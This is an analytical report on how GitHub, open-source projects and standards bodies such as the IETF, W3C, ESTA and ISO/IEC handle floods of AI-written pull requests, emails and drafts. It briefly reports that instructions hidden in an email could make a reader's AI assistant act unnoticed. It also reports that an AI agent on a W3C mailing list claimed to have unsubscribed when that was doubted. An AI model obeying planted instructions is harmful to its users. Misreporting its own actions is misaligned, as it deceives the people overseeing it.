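In June, GitHub (2026) added a less drastic option. A project can now limit how many pull requests each person without permission to change the code may have open at once. Someone who reaches the limit must close one or get one merged before opening another. Drafts do not count, but pull requests opened by a person's AI agent do. Maintainers can exempt trusted contributors by adding them to a bypass list, which does not give them permission to change the code.

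GitHub has since extended these controls. Organisations can set one limit for all their repositories, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level*. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) reports that projects can also stop outsiders from opening issues. Administrators can archive an unwanted pull request, which closes it and hides it from everyone else but keeps a record, as the newsletter Main Branch explains.

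GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* justifies the limits by the growth in activity. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests across the site in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026. This is evidence of more work but not of more slop, since somebody accepted them all. GitHub's better argument is that people who can have only a few pull requests open at once must decide which ones matter most before a maintainer has to read anything.

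The same article quotes three satisfied maintainers. One of them, Nicholas Tindle of the AI agent project AutoGPT, said the limit had "helped us want to review pull requests again", though at that point he only expected it to help with the project's backlog. GitHub chose the quotations and published them soon after the feature appeared. Nobody appears to have compared projects that use the limits with similar ones that do not.

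Limiting how many pull requests each person can have open protects a project from someone who sends many at once, but doesn't help when they come from many different people. The 1,786 flagged pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' sample came from 1,074 people. Counting only those pull requests, even a limit of one open at a time per person would have stopped at most 712 (40%), and probably far fewer, because most closed quickly, which would have let the author open another.

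Apache DataFusion, a toolkit for building database systems, has had both problems. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026), one of its maintainers explains that the project introduced per-person limits after some people submitted ten or more pull requests in a day. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that the backlog grew from about 300 open pull requests in the summer to 500 by mid-October. The number of people opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October, and per-person limits cannot control that growth.

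DataFusion also changed its reviews in other ways, so its backlog doesn't show the effect of the limits alone. Lamb used to feel that anyone who took the trouble to open a pull request deserved a proper review. Lamb now plans to focus on people who use the software, and tries to match the effort spent on a review to the effort the author seems to have made.

GitHub's limits do not stop people who spread their submissions across many projects. Lamb found accounts that had sent pull requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days. GitHub said in June that it was exploring ways to catch this. It also planned to exempt people from the limits automatically if, for example, they already had a pull request merged in the project or had an older account. By mid-November it had introduced some exemptions, according to Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers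 Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article. A merged pull request is decent evidence that someone can do useful work, but account age is much weaker evidence because a spammer can wait for an account to get older.

Trusting known contributors is also risky. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) points out that in two major attacks on open source software, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious versions came from accounts that people already trusted. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* (Choinière, 2026), a developer of the mapping program GRASS describes setting the limit at 20 open pull requests per user, high enough not to bother regular contributors, and leaving the bypass list empty so that the limit would still apply if someone hijacked a regular contributor's account.

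MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that some projects, including the drawing tool tldraw and the agent framework Flue, have stopped accepting outside pull requests and now have their own AI agents write the changes. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had almost 800 open pull requests and more than 1,000 open issues by late June, and now uses agents to work on the backlog. With this approach, agents typically reproduce a reported bug, write a fix and review it before a person decides whether to merge it. Outsiders can still help by describing a problem well, but at projects like tldraw they no longer learn the code by having a maintainer review their changes.

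## The IETF: AI-written drafts and emails without an agreed rule

IETF participants have argued since February 2026 about what to do with AI-written emails and drafts. By early December there was no sign that they had agreed on a guideline. A software project that receives too many pull requests can stop accepting them from strangers, as tldraw has, but the IETF can't easily do the same because it lets anyone join its mailing lists, post an Internet-Draft and object to other people's proposals.

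### Why the IETF is exposed

About 52,000 email addresses subscribe to IETF lists, according to the transcript of its July plenary in Vienna (IETF, 2026). Working group chairs look for rough consensus and don't count votes, so a hundred AI-written messages of support should carry no more weight than one. AI-written objections are harder to deal with in such numbers, since somebody has to read each one to see whether it raises a real problem.

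A bad email to an IETF working group also takes up more people's time than a bad pull request on GitHub. The email reaches every subscriber at once, while one maintainer can close the pull request before anyone else looks at it. If 60 people each spend two minutes on a long email before giving up, they lose two hours in total on something that may have taken the sender a few seconds.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, a talk at the Vienna meeting, Mark Nottingham warned that the IETF's openness "may be a vulnerability". AI-generated drafts were flooding working groups, and some participants appeared to be partly or fully autonomous bots. As on GitHub, the effort of contributing had become a weaker sign that a contributor was serious. Nottingham said it is "hard to recommend taking serious work to a circus", and he fears that experts will take their work elsewhere.

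The IETF also favours proposals that somebody has already implemented, a tradition it calls "running code". Its chair, Roman Danyliw, told the plenary that AI changes this too, because people can now produce a lot of code very quickly. A working program still shows that the specification can be implemented, even if AI wrote the program, but it is then much weaker evidence that anyone wants the protocol enough to invest in it.

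Nobody at the meeting gave figures for the number of AI-written drafts or messages, so the evidence is what experienced participants reported. Martin Thomson complained to the plenary of a "flood" of AI slop, especially in the groups that decide where new proposals should go. Danyliw said the IETF's leaders were hearing similar complaints from participants, reviewers and working group chairs. These people are well placed to notice a change, but some may be mistaking clumsy human-written drafts for AI-written ones.

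### The complaint of February 2026

On 7 February 2026 Nick Hilliard wrote to the IETF's general discussion list about "AI slop emails" in a couple of working groups. The emails were badly thought through and looked as if someone had pasted them from a chatbot. When others pointed out mistakes, the senders replied with oddly polite messages that either admitted or denied a misunderstanding. Hilliard suspected that the senders were giving a group's discussions to a model, asking it to respond and pasting the answers back, perhaps with some steering.

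Hilliard accepted that language models had good uses, such as helping people who struggle with English, but expected specialists to burn out if they had to keep reading replies a model had produced in seconds. Hilliard asked whether the IETF had any guidelines on using models constructively, and John Levine answered that it did not.

Kathleen Moriarty, who teaches, replied with a human-in-the-loop rule for students: their teacher must not be the first person to read their assignment. She also suspected that models would do badly on the IETF's newest work because their training data would not cover it. This objection is weaker when a model can read the working group's documents before answering, as many now can. Rob Sayre found models useful for picking through large amounts of material but called them "unreliable narrators", and objected to people sending their output to the list unedited.

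The discussion grew to more than 80 messages, nearly half of them under a new subject line about disclosure. Bob Hinden liked the idea of requiring authors to disclose when they had written an Internet-Draft with AI tools, but thought the requirement probably should not apply to emails. Treating them differently makes some sense, because a draft may eventually become a standard and its author has to write the disclosure only once. If every email carried a label, readers might soon stop noticing it, and one participant later compared such labels to the cookie notices on websites. But Hinden's proposal would not have addressed Hilliard's original complaint, which was about emails.

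Levine expected the people with the worst AI-written drafts to lie about them. Some might not know English well enough to understand the rule, and others might work for an employer who pays a bonus for publishing an RFC. Levine still thought the IETF should ask about AI use, but should also prepare for people who did not comply. The bonus would be an incentive much like curl's bug bounty, where reporters soon stopped admitting that they had used AI. For people who misunderstand the rule, a clearer explanation in their own language might be enough.

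On copyright, Phillip Hallam-Baker suggested that the IETF might be unable to accept AI slop in drafts because someone who only wrote a prompt can't know whether the result infringes anyone's rights. Levine called this "an excellent point" and said the IETF had been lucky that outsiders had not objected to borrowed text in its documents. QEMU bans AI-generated code for much the same reason.

The argument is a little weaker for the IETF, because IETF authors routinely copy text from one document to another. A model that writes in the style of an RFC may well reproduce passages from other RFCs, which the IETF generally considers normal if the author acknowledges it. But an author who doesn't know where the model got a passage can't acknowledge the source, and the model may have taken the passage from something other than an RFC.

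### Brian Carpenter's rule for published RFCs

Brian Carpenter, of the University of Auckland, took part in the February discussion and in April posted *Ethical aspects of RFC authorship* (Carpenter, 2026). The draft covers who deserves credit as an author and proposes guidelines on disclosing AI use. It is addressed to the working group that sets policy for the whole RFC series, which includes documents from several bodies besides the IETF.

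The sixth revision of *Principles and Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship* (Carpenter, 2026) appeared on 3 August. Under its guidelines, authors or editors "remain entirely responsible for any content generated by AI" and for all intellectual property matters. They may not credit an AI tool as an author. Carpenter regards AI as "no different in principle from older tools like spelling checkers" when they use it only to correct grammar, translate or make other purely editorial changes.

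If "a substantial part of the document was created by AI", the last guideline would have authors disclose this in the acknowledgements, where they would also credit other material they had not written. Carpenter does not want readers to be misled about who wrote the document. The guidelines do not define "substantial", and Carpenter wants people to interpret them with judgement, not as rigid rules.

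Carpenter has marked the disclosure rule as an open issue and asks in a note whether to include it at all. The abstracts of the April and May versions mentioned guidelines on disclosing AI use, but the August abstract refers only to "the use of software tools".

The guidelines would do little about the flood of drafts, even if everyone followed them. They apply only to the final, approved text sent to the RFC editors, and Carpenter explicitly excludes drafts. By the time the IETF approves an RFC, a working group and the steering group have examined it closely. A careless AI-written draft will almost never get that far, so its author would rarely have to disclose anything. Disclosure at that final stage could still help readers and anyone investigating a copyright complaint years later.

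In June, Carpenter asked the working group's chairs to consider adopting an earlier version of *Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship* (Carpenter, 2026), and admitted to being biased on both of the issues it left open. There is no sign that the chairs did so. The August version was still one person's proposal, and it expires in February 2027 unless Carpenter renews it. Even if the group approved it, each body that publishes RFCs could make exceptions.

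### Why one reader ignores AI-sounding messages

*Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) is the most detailed discussion of AI-written emails. It grew out of an exchange on an IETF list, where Chong Feng, who is not a native English speaker, had used AI to express an argument. Stephen Farrell, of Trinity College Dublin, recognised the style and stopped engaging. The two then decided to write about the problem together, each setting out their own side. Their draft covers emails, slides, chat messages and comments on GitHub, but not the text of Internet-Drafts.

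Farrell lists several signs, or "tells", that someone has used AI:

- excessive praise for the message they are answering, such as "You've asked exactly the right question"
- too many geometric terms, such as "seam" and "dimensions"
- stock phrasing, for which Farrell invents the example "Fifteen wibbles: two designs"
- long, complicated "walls of text"
- replies that arrive faster than a person could have written them

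Eric Rescorla, another participant, had noticed the same habits. At the July plenary he complained that he kept getting messages that begin "here's the scene", where "scene" may be a transcriber's mishearing of "seam".

Farrell is more troubled by a lack of uncertainty. People who use AI seem not to ask others what they meant, perhaps because the model picks a likely meaning and treats it as correct. That could do real damage in a standards body, where two engineers can use the same word for different things for weeks before either notices. It is also a better reason for distrust than frequent use of the word "seam", because it concerns how people argue as well as how they write.

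A reader who sees these signs can't tell how much of the message came from the sender. Farrell concludes that "the only rational action" seems to be to treat the message as spam, even if the sender is a real person everybody knows, because the reader still can't be sure they are discussing anything with that person.

Skipping emails that seem AI-written is a reasonable way for someone with hundreds of unread messages to save time. A wrong guess harms the sender much less than a suspension from Stack Overflow would. But a working group can't treat objections this way, because an AI-written email may correctly identify a flaw that will make a protocol fail whether or not anyone replies. Chairs judging rough consensus therefore have to consider objections that most of the group may have skipped, and somebody has to read those emails closely enough to find them.

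Farrell acknowledges that ignoring people "won't scale" if more of them use AI or the tools stop leaving signs. Some participants thought the IETF had other defences in its slow pace and its meetings, in person and online, where people have to answer for themselves and colleagues can find out whether they understand their own proposals. However, about half the respondents to the IETF's 2026 community survey said they had never attended one of its main meetings, so many participants meet only on the mailing lists.

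### Feng's workflow and access for non-native speakers

Feng follows several working groups and describes using AI at almost every stage. An assistant scans the mailing lists and flags threads that may need a reply. Feng reads the original messages and decides what to think, sometimes asking the AI for the strongest argument on the other side. The AI then writes an English draft. Feng checks whether it expresses the intended meaning and asks for changes, often over several rounds. Feng personally sends the result.

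The drafts tend to hedge between positions when Feng has a definite view. A reader might not notice, because a balanced email looks normal, but the hedging could mislead a chair who is trying to work out how strongly people object. Feng therefore judges each draft by whether it "says what I meant", not by whether it reads well.

Feng sums up the approach as "Humans originate. AI executes" and argues that AI systems can never originate ideas because of how they work. That claim was hard to defend by 2026, but the workflow does not depend on it. Someone who argues for a change to a protocol should know why they want it and be able to defend it, even if a model could have thought of it first.

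The case for letting people work like this is strong. The IETF conducts its business in English, and an engineer who understands a fault in a protocol can still struggle to explain it precisely in a second language. Hilliard, Farrell and Nottingham, who all complain about AI-written messages, accept that AI can help with this. One participant in the discussion of Farrell and Feng's draft pointed out that well-connected people with good English had always had an easier time at the IETF.

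APNIC's *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026), a blog post from the organisation that distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, extends the argument to other internet governance bodies. They too work overwhelmingly in English, and many participants routinely translate their ideas into it. The post recommends openness to AI tools that help these people express themselves, provided they disclose their use. Disclosure would let readers skip AI-assisted text if they wished, but they might miss ideas that would have helped them understand a proposal.

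But needing help with English doesn't justify every use of AI. Translating a finished argument leaves most of the decisions to the writer. Feng settles on a position and has the AI write the English draft, so the model may choose the examples, the order and some of the reasoning. Carpenter's exemption for translation might not cover that if the IETF applied it to emails. A sender could show how much the AI added by posting the original text below the English version, where readers of the original language could compare the two.

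Access to AI is also unequal, and one participant worried that the IETF might assume everyone has the time and money for these tools, which would create another barrier. Another argued that people who produce text faster might inevitably understand it less. Feng's workflow is a counterexample because it involves several rounds of checking, but nobody else can see that checking, and the senders Hilliard complained about might say they check their text too.

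Feng and other careful users therefore suffer because of careless ones. Farrell and Feng list this among the risks, and add that everyone's messages could start to sound alike. They also warn that a sender may accept a draft that subtly changes their position, or knowingly send views they do not hold and later blame the tool.

### Would it be better if the signs disappeared?

Farrell and Feng could not agree on whether it would be good or bad overall if AI-assisted messages no longer showed any signs of AI. They don't record who took which side, but their separate sections suggest that Farrell thought it would be bad and Feng thought it would be good. Farrell uses the signs to decide what to ignore. Feng is developing a personal AI agent, Odyssey, that stores its user's interests, past positions and ways of reasoning, so that its drafts become more like what the user would have written alone.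 Feng regards that as more transparent, because the text would represent the author more accurately.

If the signs disappeared, readers would have to judge Feng's arguments on their merits, which is how the IETF is supposed to work. They would also lose an easy way to recognise carelessness. Someone who edits a draft closely usually removes the excessive praise and walls of text, so AI-assisted messages that still contain them are probably worse on average than those that don't.

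A convincing imitation of someone's style would create a further problem. Several participants said they use a person's "voice", which they have learned over the years, to interpret and evaluate what that person writes. An agent that reproduces the voice could make a hasty message look considered. An update to the underlying model might also change the voice overnight, even though the person's views had stayed the same.

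At curl, an AI-like style stopped being a useful warning sign once every report involved some AI. If AI use becomes as common on the IETF's mailing lists, following Farrell's policy would mean ignoring nearly everyone who posts.

Farrell and Feng offer four recommendations, which they call "extremely tentative":

- Form a position before using AI.
- Check that the AI's text expresses that position, and correct it if the AI has softened or shifted it.
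- Always be open about how you used AI.
- Ask other people about their use of AI if you suspect it, on the list if necessary, but without accusing them.

The last of these would change the IETF's habits most. A polite question gives someone like Feng a chance to explain, which Farrell's silence did not. But it also adds an email to the list, and the suspected sender can have a model write the answer. Their entire conclusion is "It's too early to say really." Their one firm recommendation is that the IETF develop guidelines, because people may otherwise lose confidence in email discussions.

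### Guidance written for AI tools

Newcomers rarely know an organisation's unwritten rules, and some participants doubted that newcomers would read a written policy on AI either. One participant suggested publishing advice that people could give to their AI agents, such as to put the main point first, avoid jargon and check claims before posting. Nottingham had already written similar advice and presented it in Vienna.

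Nottingham's *ietf-skill*, a set of plain text instructions that a user installs for an AI assistant, includes guidance on taking part in discussions. The assistant may draft a message, but a person has to send it and be able to defend it, not merely approve it. The assistant should disclose its involvement and how closely someone supervised it. It should also write tersely, cite only sources that exist, keep to the group's agreed scope and avoid reopening settled questions. Nottingham adds that people persuade the IETF with good arguments, not with volume or many "+1" messages.

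Nottingham's instructions also cover how to read IETF discussions. A model that summarises a mailing list may report that a group has agreed when the loudest people have only stopped arguing. The instructions explain that nothing is decided until a chair declares it, and that agreement within a working group is not yet agreement of the whole IETF. They also warn against treating an engineer's opinion as the position of the engineer's employer.

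A second tool, *ietf-llm*, collects meeting transcripts, emails, drafts and other records so that a model can search them. A user might ask what objections a proposal is likely to meet, based on past discussions. Good answers would save a working group from repeating old arguments. Another of Nottingham's examples is asking a model to describe any bias by a group's chairs. This could help someone make a fair complaint, but it could also make weak complaints very easy to produce.

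Instructions like these reach people who would never look for a policy, but only if they install the instructions, and those who do are probably already trying to behave well. The Linux kernel project put its rules where any AI assistant working on the code should find them, and most contributors still left out the disclosure tag. Nottingham describes the instructions as personal opinions at an early stage and concedes that tools are "probably not enough".

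AI reading tools also affect how people understand consensus, even if humans write every email on a list. Nottingham notes that models increasingly shape what participants believe a group has decided. During the discussion of Farrell and Feng's draft, somebody passed on a model's description of the debate as "constructive rather than polarised". The IETF's administrators used Claude to read about 240 free-text answers to their community survey. Such summaries are convenient, but they can easily leave out the one technical objection that matters most under rough consensus.

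Another risk is to security. Farrell and Feng warn that someone could hide instructions for AI tools in an email, for example in a formatted version that the public archive does not display. A participant's AI assistant might then follow those instructions without the participant noticing anything unusual.

### What moderators may do

The IETF's new policy on disruptive behaviour, published as *IETF Community Moderation* (Eggert and Lear, 2026), was not written for AI and never mentions it. On 10 February, three days after Hilliard's complaint, the IESG announced that it had approved the policy (*Protocol Action*, 2026).

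Working group chairs remain mainly responsible for their own lists. A new team of moderators can step in if chairs don't respond, or if someone disrupts several groups at once. The second power could be useful against AI agents, which can easily post to many lists, while a chair may see only one of them. Chairs and moderators can:

- limit how often someone posts
- review messages before they appear
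- admonish someone privately or publicly
- suspend someone from one or more lists, temporarily or indefinitely

Posting limits look like the best of these options for handling floods of AI-written email, because nobody has to prove that AI wrote anything. Reviewing messages before they go out doesn't require proof either, and it spares hundreds of people from reading a bad email. But one reviewer has to read every message and becomes responsible for deciding which objections a working group sees.

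Moderators can't delete messages, close someone's account on the IETF's document system or keep anyone out of a meeting, so the policy gives them little power over large numbers of drafts. They can treat unsolicited bulk messages as spam without the reporting that other measures require. It is unclear whether a stream of AI-written replies counts as bulk mail, since each reply may be different and at least superficially on topic.

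The policy does not treat disagreement with the rough consensus as disruptive in itself. This protection matters more now that a chair could be tempted to dismiss a persistent objector as a bot. Anyone who disagrees with a moderation decision can appeal to the responsible director, then to the steering group and finally to the Internet Architecture Board, another of the IETF's leadership bodies. Moderators must announce suspensions of more than 14 days. Someone suspended indefinitely can ask to return after a year.

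Nottingham asked whether it is disruptive to let a model argue a case on a mailing list on its own, and whether it is harassment, or at least unprofessional, to announce that you are ignoring someone because you think they are a bot. He also asked whether the answers change if a real person is using AI carelessly. The policy does not settle these questions.

A moderator could probably act against an autonomous agent that posted too much or kept going off topic, because the policy already treats off-topic discussion as disruptive. An agent that made a few good points would be a harder case. Farrell and Feng's polite question seems better than a public accusation, because a mistaken accusation could humiliate someone whose English merely sounds unusual. A reader who is sure that a message is AI-written can quietly ignore the sender.

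The new powers did not take effect immediately. At the July plenary, Danyliw named six volunteers as the first moderators, but they still had to write their procedures, consult the community and get the steering group's approval. Until then, chairs had to use the older process, which Eggert and Lear call "slow and cumbersome". That process assumes that a disruptive person is misguided and will listen to reason. This is doubtful if the person is pasting in a model's replies, and it cannot be true if no person is involved in the posting.

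### A forum, but no guideline

Several people at the July plenary asked the leadership to act. Thomson said the IETF's old defences against unproductive work were "no longer adequate to the task". Rescorla was more worried about email than drafts, and described sending ten lines and getting fifty back because the other person had put them into Claude. Rescorla wanted new norms, and wanted chairs to intervene more when people appear to be posting a model's output. Erik Nygren asked whether the IETF needed to react faster in some areas, such as the registries that assign protocol numbers first come, first served.

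Danyliw agreed that the existing arrangements were inadequate and promised to work out "in the coming months" how to create a forum on AI. The forum would consider how to benefit from AI as well as how to limit the damage, and would need more structure than a mailing list. Danyliw did not know whether the result would be an RFC or something less formal.

Participants' suggestions range from a code of conduct with bans to a wiki page that people could keep updating. Nottingham also raised the possibility of giving drafts less weight until a group agrees on the problem it wants to solve, which resembles Ghostty's requirement that newcomers describe a change before submitting code. Giving drafts less weight would reduce the advantage of producing a long one quickly, and nobody would have to determine who wrote it. However, a model can also generate a plausible problem description.

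A wiki page would be the quickest of these to write and change, though people could ignore it more easily than an RFC. An IETF-wide RFC would need rough consensus, so its supporters would have to answer every objection on the same crowded lists. APNIC's post reports that over the past 18 months to two years, opinion has moved from a strong presumption against AI in such discussions towards the view that careful use may be beneficial overall. A clear divide remains between people who want to exclude machine-generated text and people who rely on it.

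## W3C, ESTA and the formal standards organisations

The IETF has yet to agree on rules or advice about AI, but other standards bodies have written some. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, offers suggestions. ESTA, a trade association that writes standards for stage lighting and other entertainment technology, bans AI. ISO and IEC, two of the largest international standards bodies, allow it but restrict which tools people may use. None of the four appears to have published figures on how often people break these rules, or evidence that the rules have helped.

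### W3C's advice

The W3C Advisory Board's *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work*, dated 24 March 2026, is the first public position statement from the board, which advises W3C's staff on strategy and process. One of its two authors, Elena Lape, is optimistic about AI and the other, Hidde de Vries, is a sceptic, according to W3C's *Advisory Board publishes Position Statement on AI in Standards Work*. De Vries writes in *LLMs in the standards process* that the note records what the board mostly agrees on and that de Vries's own opinions are "a bit more extreme".

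The board mainly favours AI for work that a group can check quickly. Someone who knows the subject well can have a coding assistant build a rough demonstration of a proposed web feature or write tests for it. A group that sees many examples during a meeting can learn sooner whether an idea works. The board also recommends models for spellchecking, editing, looking for gaps in existing standards and brainstorming names. A bad name does little harm because the group can reject it.

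The note warns that a model may reproduce copyrighted text, and that participants may leak W3C members' confidential material by giving it to a model, especially through a free product. AI-written text and code can also contain errors that are hard to find. Models are unlikely to help define something that does not exist yet, because their training data may leave out the latest emails and meetings. Even a model that can read the group's records has no information about unrecorded conversations.

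The board also worries about "second-hand burdening", where people use AI to write long arguments that others then have to read, although W3C's participants already wrote at length before AI. The last risk it lists is to the climate, because it considers AI's use of energy and water disproportionate compared with writing by hand. It gives no figures, and the difference would depend on the model and on how long a person would otherwise have spent at a computer.

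The note lets each participant decide whether to use AI, but they remain responsible for the result. It suggests guardrails but does not require them. The Advisory Board endorses the note, but W3C and its members do not. A chair could therefore cite it when asking someone to post shorter messages, but it would be a poor basis for punishing anyone.

### Bots on a W3C mailing list

The W3C's Credentials Community Group, which works on digital credentials such as electronic diplomas, needed firmer rules almost immediately. In February 2026, some members privately wondered whether certain newcomers were bots. Manu Sporny had met some of the newcomers and knew they were people, but he found it hard to tell where "the LLM's opinion overtakes the individual's opinion" (quoted in Rowat, 2026).

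By April the group was dealing with an AI agent on its mailing list. Andrieu (2026) emailed the agent to ask it to unsubscribe. It replied that it had done so, but Andrieu wondered whether this was true. The group already had a rule against bots, but its chairs were having trouble with the moderation tools.

On 8 April one of the chairs, Alkhraishi (2026), told members that the rule would stay and asked what they wanted to do about AI in specifications. The full message, which Herman (2026) quotes, gives three options. The group could ban AI from specification work too, allow models and agents if people disclosed their use, or allow models but not autonomous agents. Under either of the last two, a person would have to review and approve the output. The chairs thought members should not have to spend time reading something nobody had spent time writing. They also acknowledged that AI helps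 the many members who struggle with English.

Daniel Hardman cared most about accountability. If a known member uses a model, the group can deal with that member in the usual ways, but it can't do this with an agent whose owner is hiding. Herman accepted responsibility for anything published under his own name, whatever tools he had used, and warned that people would take their work elsewhere if W3C restricted AI. At the IETF, Nottingham fears that too much AI-generated material will drive experts away. Both could be right about different people, so these warnings do not help much in choosing a rule.

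Long (2026) wanted to keep AI-written posts off the list for the time being, but would allow AI help with grammar and vocabulary. For other work, Long suggested simple stamps showing how much AI had contributed, modelled on Creative Commons licence icons. Readers could understand a stamp at a glance, but it would depend on the writer's honesty, just as the Linux kernel's Assisted-by tag did. In a message that Carvalho (2026) quotes, another participant asked how anyone could tell that a model had written something, and whether text edited with a grammar plug-in might look the same.

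The chairs promised to follow W3C's rules on AI once they were "fully implemented", and linked to a draft of the Advisory Board's note. But the board had published the note two weeks earlier, and it contains advice, not rules. The group would therefore have to decide for itself how to treat specifications, and the chairs do not appear to have announced a decision.

### ESTA's ban

ESTA's Technical Standards Council approved its ban on 28 January 2026. ESTA (2026) argues that consensus depends on people working together, and that AI detracts from "human understanding, interpretation, opinion, judgment, reasoning, and bias". Bias can be worth protecting in a committee, which brings together people with different interests and expects them to disagree. If five members ask the same model what is wrong with a draft, their five votes may reflect a single opinion.

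That is a good reason to stop people from handing their judgement over to a model, but a weaker reason to stop them from using one to explain a difficult clause, which ESTA also forbids. Nobody may put any part of a draft or published standard into an AI model "for any purpose whatsoever", which would include translating it to read it. Participants may not use AI to develop a draft, form an opinion on one or support a vote. The ban applies to everyone on a voting committee and to any member of the public who comments on a draft.

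ESTA's policy lists no permitted uses of AI. It defines AI as any machine or process that performs activities "normally thought to require human intelligence", which could include a grammar checker or a search engine. ESTA probably does not intend to punish people for using those, but the policy's wording does not rule it out.

ESTA describes compliance with its policy as "inherently trust-based", but if it suspects AI use, it asks for an explanation and runs detection software. The software looks for "AI fingerprints", which ESTA defines as patterns that "positively identify" text as AI-generated. No detector can identify AI text with certainty, yet ESTA sets no maximum error rate and does not require a second tool or person to confirm the result.

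ESTA "irrevocably" dismisses a public comment if it finds fingerprints in it, and dismisses a vote if it finds them in the reason given for the vote. The commenter or voter can appeal, although that is hard to reconcile with "irrevocably". The policy does not provide for suspending anyone.

Dismissing votes is likely to affect opponents of a draft more than its supporters, because a supporter can approve without comment and leave no text to check, whereas an objector normally has to explain what is wrong. In a hypothetical committee that needs three-quarters of the votes to approve a draft, 8 of the 12 members vote in favour, so the draft fails with 67%. If the committee dismisses two of the four objections because AI helped to write them, the draft passes with 8 votes out of 10. A rule about writing tools could therefore change the content of a standard.

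A dismissed comment might also describe a real danger, such as a fault in the rules for equipment hung above an audience. Another participant could raise the same point in their own words, if anyone noticed it before the dismissal. ESTA does not appear to have published any case where it dismissed a comment or vote.

### ISO and IEC: it depends on the tool

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sell many of the standards their committees write. Their rules on AI are mostly meant to protect the text of those standards.

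In October 2024, IEC (2024) told participants not to put AI-generated text or images into its documents unless they used a tool IEC had provided. ISO allowed no exceptions in its March 2025 guidance, partly because it had no licensed tools to offer. Participants could use ChatGPT to research a technical topic and DeepL to translate other organisations' documents, but they could not put ISO text, including drafts, into either tool.

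The two bodies then released joint guidance, as ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) reported in June. The guidance sorts tools by who obtained them. Individual tools are those that participants find for themselves, whether free or paid. Other tools come from a national member, which represents a country at ISO or IEC, or from ISO and IEC themselves. The table summarises what IEC and ISO allow.

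| Task | Individual tool | National member's tool | ISO or IEC tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming and research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drafting emails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recording or transcribing meetings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Editing the text of a draft standard | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Making or editing charts of research data in a draft | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Translating a draft to understand it | No | Maybe | Yes |

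"Maybe" means that the answer may depend on trials and later decisions by ISO, IEC and their members. The table does not cover writing a new clause from scratch, but the guidance elsewhere forbids AI-generated text in standards unless it comes from an approved tool, which suggests that such a tool could write one. Participants may not use AI as a substitute for attending meetings or making decisions.

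Under the rules, an expert cannot use a personal chatbot subscription to correct a paragraph of a draft, but can use ISO's own tool to make the same correction. The result and the work of reviewing it could be identical, but the contract with the supplier is different. National members must check that a tool handles confidential information securely and that its supplier will not train models on what people enter. A paid personal subscription does not solve the problem because, as IEC pointed out in 2024, rights under someone else's licence may not pass to IEC.

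The new translation rules are a clear improvement for people who don't read English well. But a participant whose national member can't afford a secure tool will have to rely on whatever ISO and IEC provide. The guidance lists Zoom and tools within their online writing system as examples, but it doesn't guarantee everyone a translator.

The joint guidance does not require participants to disclose AI use and sets no specific penalty for breaking its rules. ISO and IEC ask participants to report possible misuse to staff and committee officers. Misuse could also break ISO's or IEC's code of conduct, which participants must follow. Neither body appears to have published a case of misuse.

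### Confidentiality, ownership and readers' time

IEC and ISO let people draft emails with any AI tool if they protect confidential information, but don't allow personal tools to be used on the text of a standard. By contrast, the chairs of W3C's Credentials Community Group barred AI from the mailing list while considering whether to allow it in specifications. IETF participants also complain at least as much about AI-written emails as about AI-written drafts.

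The difference makes sense given how the organisations work. ISO and IEC committees consist mainly of experts whom national members have nominated, so an outsider with an AI agent can't easily join one and flood it with messages. But their drafts are not public, and they sell the finished standards. The IETF publishes its drafts and standards free of charge, so it has little to lose if someone pastes one into a chatbot. But anyone can join its mailing lists and take up its readers' time, which is its scarcest resource.

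W3C is somewhere in between, since it publishes its standards freely but holds confidential material from its members. The Advisory Board's note mentions both kinds of risk. ESTA does not fit the pattern, because it justifies its ban by the value of human judgement and does not mention secrecy.

Organisations that sell standards have another reason to be cautious. US copyright requires a human author, so competitors might be free to copy passages that a model wrote. The risk is smaller if a committee has heavily revised the text, because copyright can still protect what people added.

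IEEE SA, the standards arm of the engineering society IEEE, is responsible for the Wi-Fi standards and has similar concerns. Under its *Standards Board Operations Manual*, IEEE owns the copyright in drafts as well as finished standards. IEEE SA's *Obligations for Participation in IEEE Standards Development* lets people distribute drafts only to others working on the same project, unless IEEE gives permission. A chatbot's supplier is not working on the project, so pasting a draft into a public chatbot could well break this rule, even though IEEE wrote it with human recipients in mind.

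IEEE SA's procedure for disclosing borrowed text would probably miss passages copied by an AI model. Its *Copyright FAQs for Participants* requires contributors to tell the chair about previously published material, meaning material with an apparent claim of copyright, such as a © symbol or a credit to another work. A chatbot usually omits these when it reproduces a passage, so neither the contributor nor the chair would know that they needed permission. The FAQ does not mention AI, and it is unclear whether IEEE SA has a general rule on AI-written contributions.

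The Wireless Innovation Forum, a smaller body, addressed ownership much earlier. Its *Policy On Notification Concerning AI Generated Content* (2023) requires chairs to remind people at every technical meeting that the forum's intellectual property policy also applies to AI-generated contributions. The reminder comes straight after the call for patents, when people are already thinking about ownership.

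### Who takes the minutes?

ISO, IEC and IEEE SA let officers use AI to record or transcribe meetings, under strict conditions. At ISO and IEC, the officer must tell everyone at the start and may record only if nobody objects. Any participant can also have the recording switched off while they speak. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* requires the officer to announce the recording on the agenda and again at the meeting, but treats anyone who stays as having agreed.

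IEEE SA allows only officers to record meetings, and they must use software or AI that IEEE has approved. The tool must not let other participants start a recording or obtain the transcript. These restrictions appear to rule out the AI note-takers that people bring to video calls. Officers may use the recording only to write the minutes, and must delete it once the minutes are ready.

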